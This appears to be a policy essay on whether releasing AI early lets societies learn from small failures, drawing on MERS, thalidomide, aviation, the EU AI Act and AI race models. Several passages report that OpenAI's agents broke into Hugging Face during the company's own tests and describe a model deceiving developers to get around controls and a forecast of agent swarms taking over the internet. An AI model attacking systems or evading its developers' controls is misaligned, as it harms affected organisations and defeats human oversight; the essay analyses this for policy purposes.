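In May 2015 a traveller brought Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease caused by a coronavirus, to South Korea. It spread mainly through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. The government withheld the names of the affected hospitals for more than two weeks, which angered the public.

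South Korea's parliament began amending the infectious disease law in July 2015. The changes required the government to inform the public during an outbreak and let officials use phone location and payment records to trace infections. In 2016 the country introduced a procedure for approving diagnostic tests in an emergency. It used this procedure in 2020 to approve a commercial COVID-19 test 15 days after confirming its first case on 20 January. The United States found its first case at about the same time, but its public health agency distributed a faulty test, and until 29 February regulators barred hospital laboratories from using their own tests without prior authorisation.

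By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed about 900 people in South Korea, or 17 per million, compared with more than 1,000 per million in the United States. South Korea's reforms after its MERS outbreak probably explain part of this difference, but the countries differed in many other ways. New Zealand had no MERS outbreak and recorded only 25 COVID-19 deaths that year, after closing its borders early. A small failure can help a country prepare, but countries can also prepare without one.

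| Failure | Was it visible? | Could people identify the cause? | Was it repeated? | How long did correction take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mid-air collisions | Immediately | Yes | 80 collisions in six years before the Grand Canyon | 26 months from the Grand Canyon to a new agency |
| Thalidomide | At birth, months after exposure | Only after about four years | Thousands of injuries in many countries | Days to withdraw the drug in West Germany once Lenz gave his warning; three months from publicity to the US law |
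| MERS in South Korea | Within days | Yes, a traveller and poor infection control in hospitals | One large outbreak | Two months to the first legal changes, about a year to the testing procedure |

The US reforms moved fast partly because proposals already existed. Kefauver had a bill, and when the airliners collided, Eisenhower's adviser Edward Curtis was already working on the plan that led to the new aviation agency. Politicians acted on ideas they had neglected because many people had been killed or injured. None of the AI break-ins of 2026 is known to have killed anyone. The three histories also leave out failures that governments took much longer to correct, such as leaded petrol.

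### ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act

The clearest case of an AI release changing the law is ChatGPT's effect on the EU's AI Act, which involved no accident. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated AI mainly by use, with strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and had no specific rules for models with many uses. EU governments had discussed adding such rules before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In December 2022, six days after the launch, they agreed on a text that left most of the details of those rules to the Commission.

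After ChatGPT's release, a technical gap in the rules became a political issue. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed direct duties for developers of the models behind such products. That November, France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead, but negotiators agreed on binding rules in December. The rules required all developers of general-purpose models to document them and adopt a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of the most capable models, initially those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, also had to assess risks, report incidents and provide cybersecurity protection.

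These duties began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's launch and the same month OpenAI released GPT-5. Developers of models already on the market got two more years. OpenAI had hoped that release would give policymakers time to write regulation, and it was partly right, since experience with ChatGPT led to stronger rules. But the EU was already working on a law when ChatGPT launched, and 32 months would probably not have been enough otherwise.

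### Responses to the incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. By early October, governments had responded mainly with inquiries and voluntary agreements. Some measures that looked like responses had begun before the disclosure.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in in September. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating several AI companies (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios reported that this investigation started before OpenAI's disclosure, so the break-in cannot have caused it, though it may have changed its focus.

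On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it morally binding. Two weeks earlier he had dismissed the idea of AI guardrails, and on the day of the signing he promised never to stifle the technology.

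After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It could help contain an accident that crosses borders, but it gives neither government new power over companies.

Most of the binding measures came before the break-in or rest on older law. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours. California's law on frontier models, signed in September 2025, was already in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face. The strongest response to the attack was the California attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI, which was under way by November.

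The EU's Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The timing was a coincidence, because the Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025. The postponed duties concern uses such as hiring, so they would have done little to prevent a break-in during a company's own tests.

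| Measure | Binding on companies? | Caused by the 2026 incidents? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate inquiry | No, though it can lead to legislation | Yes |
| FTC investigation | Not in itself, but the FTC can demand documents and take companies to court | It began earlier |
| White House Accord | No | Probably in part |
| US–China incident channel | No | Unclear |
| California lawsuit | A judgment would be | Yes |
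| New York and California laws on frontier models | Yes | No |
| EU delay of high-risk duties | Yes, but it postpones obligations | No |

The White House accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, slightly less time than passed between the Washington Post's story and the drug law of 1962. Congress had a bill it could strengthen in 1962, but the first federal response in 2026 settled for promises from companies. OpenAI itself called for mandatory national rules in early September. Ten weeks is too short to conclude that no law will follow, since creating the aviation agency took 26 months.

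### Getting used to failure

Repeated small failures might also make people less willing to act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raises a version of this worry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that the Hugging Face incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks more capable agents with a similar level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. If the public judges incidents only by the damage they cause, each harmless one will seem reassuring, whatever it reveals about the system.

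The 80 collisions before the Grand Canyon disaster fit the worry that people become indifferent to small failures, since funding for air traffic control fell while they were happening. But they don't prove it, because politicians may already have been paying little attention, or may have thought that collisions between small aircraft were weak evidence of the danger to airliners. Modern aviation is evidence against the idea that people always become indifferent. Commercial airlines had 51 accidents in 2025, according to IATA, most of them with no deaths, and investigators still have a duty to examine such events and do so whether or not the public is alarmed.

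AI has few equivalents to aviation's system for reporting and investigating incidents. California's law requires developers to report four kinds of critical incident. Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Developers may therefore not have to report a break-in that hurts nobody. OpenAI chose which week of the Hugging Face incident the outside investigators would cover, whereas the NTSB would not let an airline decide the scope of an investigation.

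AI companies also have more reason than pilots to fear disclosing failures. Aviation investigators keep the work of preventing accidents separate from assigning blame, while OpenAI faced a lawsuit over an incident it had documented in detail. Victims need a way to hold companies responsible, but if disclosure mainly leads to punishment, other companies may look less carefully for their own failures.

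Failures can also weaken a society's ability to respond, even if people take each one seriously. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a risk that rapid advances in AI cause a series of disruptions, each leaving institutions less stable and less able to deal with the next, until the institutions collapse together. South Korea, by contrast, had more than four years between MERS and COVID-19 to change its laws and practise using them. If COVID-19 had arrived four months after MERS, the country would have faced it with tired hospitals and few reforms.

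### Is there enough time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think societies will have time to adapt. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. It distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people and organisations to use it. They argue that each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden improvement in models does not produce an equally sudden change in the world.

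Factories took nearly 40 years after the first central power station to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, because safety limited how quickly companies could expand each round of testing. Narayanan and Kapoor found that most of about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about people, such as assessing the risk of crime, still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption has grown since, but not suddenly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on one Census Bureau measure.

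Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, much as Wildavsky did, and policies that reduce uncertainty. Their example of correction after failure is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Automated trading probably played a part, and about five weeks later regulators approved new circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share after a sharp move. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They present slow diffusion of AI as the median outcome, not a certainty, and reject scenarios in which AI rapidly improves itself.

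Their argument is persuasive about jobs, schools and hospitals but weaker on loss of control, because they assume that AI's risks come mainly from deployment and that the speed of development therefore matters much less. The attack on Hugging Face came out of a company's own tests, so slow adoption by other businesses would not have limited it. Software that can break into systems spreads whether or not its targets have adopted it.

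AI companies also face fewer of the delays that slowed electrification. They can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests that this has already sped up progress. In his September essay, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is one executive's forecast, and its timing could be badly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor could also answer that people contained the Hugging Face attack, as we would expect under a strategy of resilience.

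But if Amodei is even roughly right, the usual pace of correction is too slow. At the pace METR measured for 2019 to 2025, the length of task that AI agents can complete grows about 13-fold in 26 months, which is how long it took to get a new aviation agency after the Grand Canyon collision. It grows about 24-fold in 32 months, the time between ChatGPT's launch and the start of the EU's duties for general-purpose models. Danger may not grow in proportion to task length, but a rule designed around one generation of systems would still take effect when much stronger ones were in use.

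Governments moved fastest when they already had the power to act. Stock market regulators introduced circuit breakers without needing a new law, and South Korea approved a COVID-19 test in 15 days under a procedure it had created in 2016. The equivalent for AI would be an authority that can inspect a company's systems and order it to stop before a serious incident happens. New York's law sets up an office to oversee the largest developers and receive incident reports, but the office has not yet had to decide how to respond to one.

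## Does early release speed up competition between developers?

Rival developers usually respond to a release faster than governments do. Google reportedly declared an internal emergency within about three weeks of OpenAI launching ChatGPT, while the EU's duties for general-purpose models began 32 months after the launch. If releases make rivals build stronger systems sooner, governments will have less time to respond.

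### How a release could help rivals

A release shows rivals that something works and that people want it, even if they have no access to the model's code or weights. ChatGPT attracted a million users in five days, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*. That showed other companies there was a market for chatbots. The effect is probably largest for the first product of its kind.

Success also attracts money and staff. Quartz lists Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI among the events that followed the launch, along with a rush by Chinese technology companies to build their own chatbots. TechSpot's *Silicon Valley's AI boom turns into a battle for brains* describes some companies offering researchers nine-figure pay by 2025, with Meta bidding most aggressively. Hiring partly shifts progress from one company to another, since a researcher who leaves OpenAI for Meta helps Meta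 and sets OpenAI back. New money probably speeds up development more, because it pays for computing power that companies could not otherwise afford.

Revenue pays for part of the next model. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI predicted nearly $10 billion in ChatGPT revenue for 2025. The company was still spending more than it earned and counting on raising another $100 billion, so its sales mattered partly because they reassured investors.

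A company with customers can also lose them if it delays. An unnamed source told Fortune (2025) that if Google overtook OpenAI in raw performance, it would basically kill OpenAI's business of selling access to other developers. The source said Google might also give its Gemini chatbot away and destroy OpenAI's subscription business. This pressure affects both the company that released first and its rivals.

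### Google's response to ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By 22 December, SiliconANGLE (2022) had reported, citing the New York Times, that Google saw such tools as a "code red" threat to its search engine. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had rearranged dozens of executive meetings to deal with them. 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* reports that Google also moved teams onto developing and releasing AI products ahead of a conference expected in May.

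In January 2023, Business Insider's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* reported that Google had asked for help responding to ChatGPT from its founders, who had stepped back in 2019. Google launched its chatbot Bard in March, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. The Decoder relayed reports that Google planned more than 20 AI products that year and wanted to add generative AI within months to every service with over a billion users.

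According to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, ChatGPT had probably pushed others to deploy. Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, called the competition a race to the bottom and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved or could be misused.

Google's account partly supports her. Pichai later said that when ChatGPT appeared, Google's chatbot still had many problems and people would not have accepted it from Google. Goldman notes that some of the products that followed had embarrassing faults, including search summaries that told users to eat glue and rocks. These failures were survivable, and Google could learn from them, as defenders of early release would expect. But they don't show that Google would have made the same mistakes on a slower schedule.

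### What would have happened without ChatGPT?

When ChatGPT came out, Google already had a chatbot, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that in a different world the company would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". Bard came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so if he meant a few months from ChatGPT's release, that release hardly changed the date of Google's first chatbot. But Pichai has reasons to say that Google was nearly ready, and his estimate covers only one product, not whether Google would have reassigned teams or planned 20 other products that year.

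Scott Alexander noted on Astral Codex Ten in 2023 that Google, Facebook and Anthropic all had comparable language models a few months after OpenAI's, and that start-ups had matched DALL-E, its image generator, within months. He concluded that OpenAI had gained no commanding lead and had only moved everyone forward together. But rivals who caught up that quickly may already have been close enough to arrive at about the same time anyway, so their speed doesn't show that OpenAI's releases accelerated them.

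The forecasts that Alexander cited have the same weakness. He blamed OpenAI's investment and research in general for moving Metaculus's date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, without tying the shift to ChatGPT. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasts put the first general AI system in October 2032 and a weaker form of general AI in August 2028. The October 2032 date is later than the one forecasters had given for superintelligence three years earlier. The comparison is rough because the questions and the people answering them differ, but it supports Alexander's suspicion that the 2023 forecast was an overreaction.

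Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, debated the size of the effect in June 2023. His *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) had listed successful but careful AI companies among the ways to reduce risk. A commenter objected that such companies push the leader to go faster. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers near the front at the time, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed longer with ChatGPT before moving on. The commenter roughly estimated that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer, mainly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner than it otherwise would have.

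Karnofsky agreed about the direction of the effect but thought it was small, because there would be many competitors whatever any one company did. He also thought it was a big leap to conclude that a product coming out some months early would bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. The commenter replied that it would bring transformative AI forward by at least as much as the product's head start, since early money, staff and demand for chips compound.

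Karnofsky then asked what would have happened if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back but released GPT-4 on the same date. Research would have continued, and the established developers already had enough money to work at nearly full speed for those few months. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive. The delay would have mattered a lot if ChatGPT set off a rush of money and talent that needed time to take effect, but little if investors respond to the quality of the best visible system, since GPT-4 would soon have impressed them anyway. He guessed the truth lay between the two. He also pointed out that politicians would have started paying attention later, which would have offset some of the benefit of a delay.

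Neither of them had a way to measure the effect. Even if the commenter's figure measured the time lost to release (s in the break-even rule), a small gain in learning would make up for that loss over ten years, though it would take a larger gain over three. Karnofsky had been more worried about acceleration in mid-2022. After ChatGPT, he thought another careful competitor would add less to it.

### The pace since ChatGPT

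The lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware reported in 2026. Much of that money goes on data centres, which also serve customers outside the race to build stronger models.

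The performance gap between American and Chinese systems also shrank, from 9% to 2% in thirteen months (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Abiri argues that governments that give up safety rules to get ahead are therefore trading lasting protection for an advantage that disappears within months.

These figures show intense competition, but not acceleration. Epoch's index has risen at a steady rate since September 2024, even though spending has climbed. Each step may now cost more, in which case progress would have slowed without the extra money, or the extra spending may not have produced results yet. Either way, the figures don't isolate the effect of releases from everything else that makes companies invest.

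In early December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a code red of his own. Goldman reports that OpenAI postponed other projects, including its advertising plans, to improve ChatGPT, and that Altman promised a new reasoning model the following week. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, told Fortune (2025) that the company had been working on that model, GPT-5.2, for months and that the alert did not directly determine its timing, though the extra resources and focus had helped the launch. Google's release therefore probably improved a launch that was already coming, mostly by diverting resources from other products. An OpenAI employee in the same report was not worried about developers suddenly switching to Google, which suggests that the harm from delay was less immediate than Fortune's other source feared.

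### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models when competition makes developers take dangerous risks. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution s from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins, so taking more precaution makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

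A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its precaution by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. But the team also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, and it has a 1/n chance of being in one of those cases. The benefit and the cost balance when

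s = μ/(en)

Teams therefore cut precautions only if μ is less than e × n. When μ is low, teams differ little in skill, so taking risks is a good way to get ahead.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins and sets its precaution at its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would have reason to take bigger risks to overtake it. Anthropic similarly tied precaution to its lead in February 2026, when it loosened its pledge to pause so that it no longer applied if the company lacked a significant lead.

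The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of skill (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

The risk is lowest in every row when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger. But developers know a good deal about their own models, so only the last two columns are realistic. Secret development resembles the case in which each team knows only its own capability, and release moves teams towards the last column, where they also know each other's. That lowers the risk in the third row and raises it in the fourth,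 so the model doesn't show whether companies should, in general, reveal what they have.

The model gives a clearer result when a release draws in new competitors. If teams know their own capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67% to 83% in the first two rows of the table. If ChatGPT made the race more dangerous, it may have done so mainly by attracting new competitors. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge, sharing technology to build trust, and favouring research paths where taking risks brings little advantage.

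The model's results depend on the assumptions that a team can gain speed by skimping on safety and that the first powerful AI settles the contest. The model also includes no earlier, weaker systems, so nobody can learn from a failure before the decisive one. It can therefore show what harm competition might do, but it cannot weigh that harm against the benefits claimed for early release.

### A catastrophe that does not deter

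One might expect developers to hold back if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not, because a global catastrophe harms those who wait as much as those who act. In his model two players compete to deploy AGI. Let V be its value if it works, π the probability that it is aligned, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, I the cost of deploying, and S the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second. The payoffs are

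Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in both payoffs and cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

and D does not appear in this condition. Without a rival, a player would deploy only if its own payoff were positive, which requires V to exceed (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The region widens as D grows. (One of his propositions subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.)

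For example, suppose that V = 50, I = 10 and π = 0.5 (all invented figures), and that the follower gets nothing.

| Cost of catastrophe (D) | Payoff from going first | Payoff from following | Value needed to deploy without a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| 100 | −35 | −50 | 120 |
| 1,000 | −485 | −500 | 1,020 |

Going first is always better by 15, however bad the catastrophe. A planner who counted both players' losses would require even more than the last column shows, because each player would lose D.

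Tan also claims that survivable disasters will not slow the race, since the winner would still take everything. His own formula allows an exception. If an incident lowers both players' estimate of π, the chance that AGI works as intended, from 0.5 to 0.25, the value needed for going first to be better doubles from 20 to 40. The players are deterred by a higher chance of failure, though not by a more destructive failure, because a failed system wins no prize. Early failures could therefore slow a race if competitors believe the same fault threatens their own systems.

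The result depends mainly on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy. If both could count on each other to wait, neither would suffer the catastrophe and D would matter again. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first.

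Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the same assumption. They set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible and argue that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. Google's response to ChatGPT and OpenAI's to Gemini 3 fit this argument. There is much less evidence about whether other developers would copy one that slowed down.

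Tan also assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, but Google was second in the chatbot market and Gemini had 650 million monthly users by October 2025. If the follower gets a quarter of the value in the example, the threshold for going first doubles from 20 to 40, and if the value is split equally there is no reason to rush. Tan would answer that AGI is different because its owner could dominate everyone else. Abiri's figures on shrinking leads are evidence against this for current systems, but they don't show whether a system that improves itself would give its owner that power.

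Tan's basic model also gives both players the same chance of producing a safe AGI. If a player instead believes it is safer than its rival, its advantage from going first grows by D × (π_self − π_rival). In the example with D = 100, a player that puts its own chance of success at 60% and its rival's at 50% would deploy first even if the system were worth nothing to it. In this version of the model, the players most worried about catastrophe have the strongest reason to race, as long as they trust themselves more than their competitors. A larger catastrophe makes a player hold back if it thinks its rival is safer, but few AI companies describe themselves as less safe than their rivals.

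### Secrecy and careful leaders

A ban on early release would not stop developers from racing in private. Companies could still see each other hiring researchers and building data centres, and they might assume the worst about models they could not test. Tan lists uncertainty about a rival's progress as a main reason to rush. Reliable monitoring would let a leader slow down if its rival was far behind, but it could also prompt a desperate rival to deploy an unsafe system if the leader was about to finish. Public releases reveal some of a company's progress, but its best models may still be unreleased.

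Releases and commercial success may also help a careful company spread good practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". Other companies can use Anthropic's published safety methods, and its reputation attracts staff and customers that competitors want. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that after a few messages those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He names no practice that spread this way, and he is describing his own company's success, so outsiders can't easily check the claim.

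Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead to manage this tension, and that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Yet in the same essay he writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, which resembles the reasoning of the player in Tan's model who thinks itself safer. He now wants legislation to set the pace, because he thinks companies need to slow down during the most dangerous period.

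In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended its decision to keep competing. He argued that if Anthropic dropped out, its competitors would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire people who want to work at the frontier. He said that by staying in, Anthropic could develop cheap safety measures that others might adopt, try out policies that regulators could later require, and gather data about what advanced AI can do.

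The commenter who had challenged Karnofsky in 2023 thought that a careful company gives up some of its caution to gain this influence. It has to attract investors and talent, which is hard to do while loudly demanding a slowdown, so in practice it will oppose rules that would substantially slow its own progress. Karnofsky answered that large companies in other industries have often supported regulation that slowed everyone down. Amodei's call for speed limits in law is some evidence for Karnofsky's view, although it came only after three more years of competition.

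Karnofsky's argument that one more competitor makes little difference becomes easier to defend as the field gets more crowded. Each developer can make this argument about its own next release and may be right every time, even if the releases together have substantially shortened the time available.

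## Is it better to slow down now or nearer the dangerous systems?

A developer that moves fast today can promise to slow down later, when its systems are nearly dangerous. The reasoning is that a year of safety work will be worth much more at that point than now, so a company should build a lead over its rivals and use it then. A related argument is that slowing down now could backfire, because progress that people hold back might arrive all at once. Both arguments are compatible with speed using up time, but they contradict the break-even rule's assumption that every year counts the same.

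### What can pile up during a slowdown

An overhang is a stock of unused resources that would allow a sudden jump in AI capability once someone used them. Computing power piles up if companies keep building data centres while nobody carries out the largest training runs. Methods pile up if researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips but nobody applies them at full scale. There can also be an overhang in how models are used, when people have not yet got existing models to do everything they can. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory software, and the extra ability came from the tools around the model.

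The size of an overhang depends on what a slowdown stops. Suppose, using invented figures, that each year the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold and better methods double what each chip can achieve. The largest run then becomes effectively eight times bigger every year. If governments stop all large runs for two years, the effective size of the next one depends on how much computing power and methods advance in the meantime.

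| What continues during the halt | Growth in computing power | Gain from methods | Effective size of the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip building and research on methods | 16× | 4× | 64× |
| Chip building only | 16× | 1× | 16× |
| Research on methods only | 1× | 4× | 4× |
| Neither | 1× | 1× | 1× |

Without the halt, developers would have reached 64 times the original size in two eightfold steps, with a year between them to study the intermediate system. After the halt, they could get there in one step and never see the intermediate system. This matters most to people who, like Boaz Barak, expect safety to come from comparing each generation of models with the last.

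Even in the first row, though, developers only catch up to where they would have been without a halt. The overhang makes the step larger, but the dangerous systems don't arrive any earlier. In practice, developers probably wouldn't catch up completely. Companies buy chips because they expect to sell what the chips produce, so investment would probably fall during a long halt. Research would probably slow too, because researchers often have to try a method at large scale to find out whether it works. They would also have to do without stronger AI assistants, and METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the use of AI. A halt would therefore probably gain some time, but less than its full length.

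Scott Alexander reconstructed a stronger version of the argument on Astral Codex Ten in 2023, using IQ scores as shorthand. People could probably cope with an AI of IQ 200 but perhaps not with one of IQ 1000, so they should want as much time as possible between the two. Researchers could study the weaker system to learn which dangerous tendencies to remove, and it might do some of the alignment work.

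One argument for working hard on AI now is that researchers will find most of the easy improvements in methods, so further progress will depend on computing power. Computing power grows slowly, because a company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to raise $1 billion for the next set. Its growth is also hard to hide, since people would probably notice a rogue AI ordering a billion dollars' worth of chips. If researchers leave the easy improvements unfound, an AI with an IQ of 200 could find them itself and reach an IQ of 1000 on the chips it already had, without anyone noticing.

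On this version of the argument, progress will come to depend on computing power as easy improvements run out. Developers worked at close to full speed after 2023, yet faster growth in computing power seems to explain little of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which suggests that plenty of improvements were still left to find. The argument may still prove right later, but three more years of fast research have not made progress depend on computing power.

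### Saving a lead for the end

Alexander also reconstructs an argument in which careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones. If the careful developers slow down now, the careless ones catch up, and alignment researchers get two more years to stop language models from saying bad words. If they keep their lead and slow down just before dangerous systems appear, researchers get two more years to stop advanced systems from making superweapons. On this argument, the later work is more valuable, so the careful developers should go at full speed until then.

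If a company could keep the two years without giving anything up, it would clearly be better to use them late. But it can keep its lead only by moving fast, which makes its rivals move faster too and leaves everyone less time. Alexander therefore described this as trading a lot of time now for a little more later. If moving at full speed uses up two years now and leaves one year at the end, the trade is worthwhile only if that late year is worth more than the two early ones.

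The bargain also depends on Alexander's two other conditions, that giving up time now gains time later and that everybody does their part until the end. Both are uncertain. If p is the chance that the company still has its lead and q is the chance that it then uses it for safety, a late year has to be worth more than 2/(p × q) early years for the bargain to be worthwhile.

| Chance the lead survives (p) | Chance the company spends it on safety (q) | Early years that one late year must be worth |
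|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2 |
| 70% | 100% | 2.9 |
| 70% | 50% | 5.7 |
| 30% | 50% | 13.3 |

The probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how quickly the case weakens. One late year could easily be as useful to a researcher as three early ones, but it is harder to believe it would be as useful as thirteen.

Alexander doubted all three conditions. DeepMind had once thought it was establishing a lead, but OpenAI caught up. He also doubted that companies that had raced for years would start behaving responsibly when the stakes rose, and use their lead for safety rather than for lucrative products. Governments might ignore a crisis or make it worse. If any condition failed, people would have given up time early on for nothing.

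The evidence since then supports his doubt about leads. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. No company has a two-year lead to use. A company that used up a three-month lead by slowing down would gain three months and then have to decide whether to let a rival pass. If the American companies all slowed down together, they could use their 6 to 12 months over Chinese models, so the argument from leads now supports an agreement between them better than it supports speed.

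### Is a late year worth more?

Amodei argues in his September 2026 essay that extra time is more useful when models are closer to being dangerous. He thinks slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have done much with the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained even a year or two before models reached critical abilities and they used that time on alignment.

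Amodei ran one of the companies that did not slow down during the period he is judging, and the alignment researchers Alexander consulted in 2023 already had plenty to study. The two accounts are partly compatible, because research on weak models can be worthwhile and still teach less than research on strong ones. But if the 2023 work had some value, a late year must be worth several early years to justify the trade, and Amodei's comparison with bacteria does not show how many it is worth.

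His argument also covers only alignment research. Legislators can start writing a law before strong models exist, and they need years to finish it, as the EU's AI Act shows. Although a pause of a few months at the end would be very useful to a laboratory, it would be almost useless to a parliament that had not already begun. Extra time is probably more useful early than late for writing laws and setting up inspection agencies.

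### The case for slowing down at once

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made the case for slowing down in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), two months before OpenAI published its 2023 statement. She wrote that people worried about AI would put enormous effort into technical alignment yet dismissed slowing down as too ambitious. She saw no reason to assume that slowing down was much harder than building a safe machine able to take over the world before anyone built a dangerous one. She had no strong view on whether anyone should take particular measures, but thought the first guess should be "a strong 'probably'".

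Grace collected the arguments she had heard for speed. Some people said that faster work would make progress smoother, and that smoothness mattered more than the total time. Others thought that progress now would force slower progress later, or that developers should get as close as possible to dangerous AI, then stop and do the safety work. This last plan depends on developers recognising the right point and stopping there, while the argument about smoothness does not require them to stop at all.

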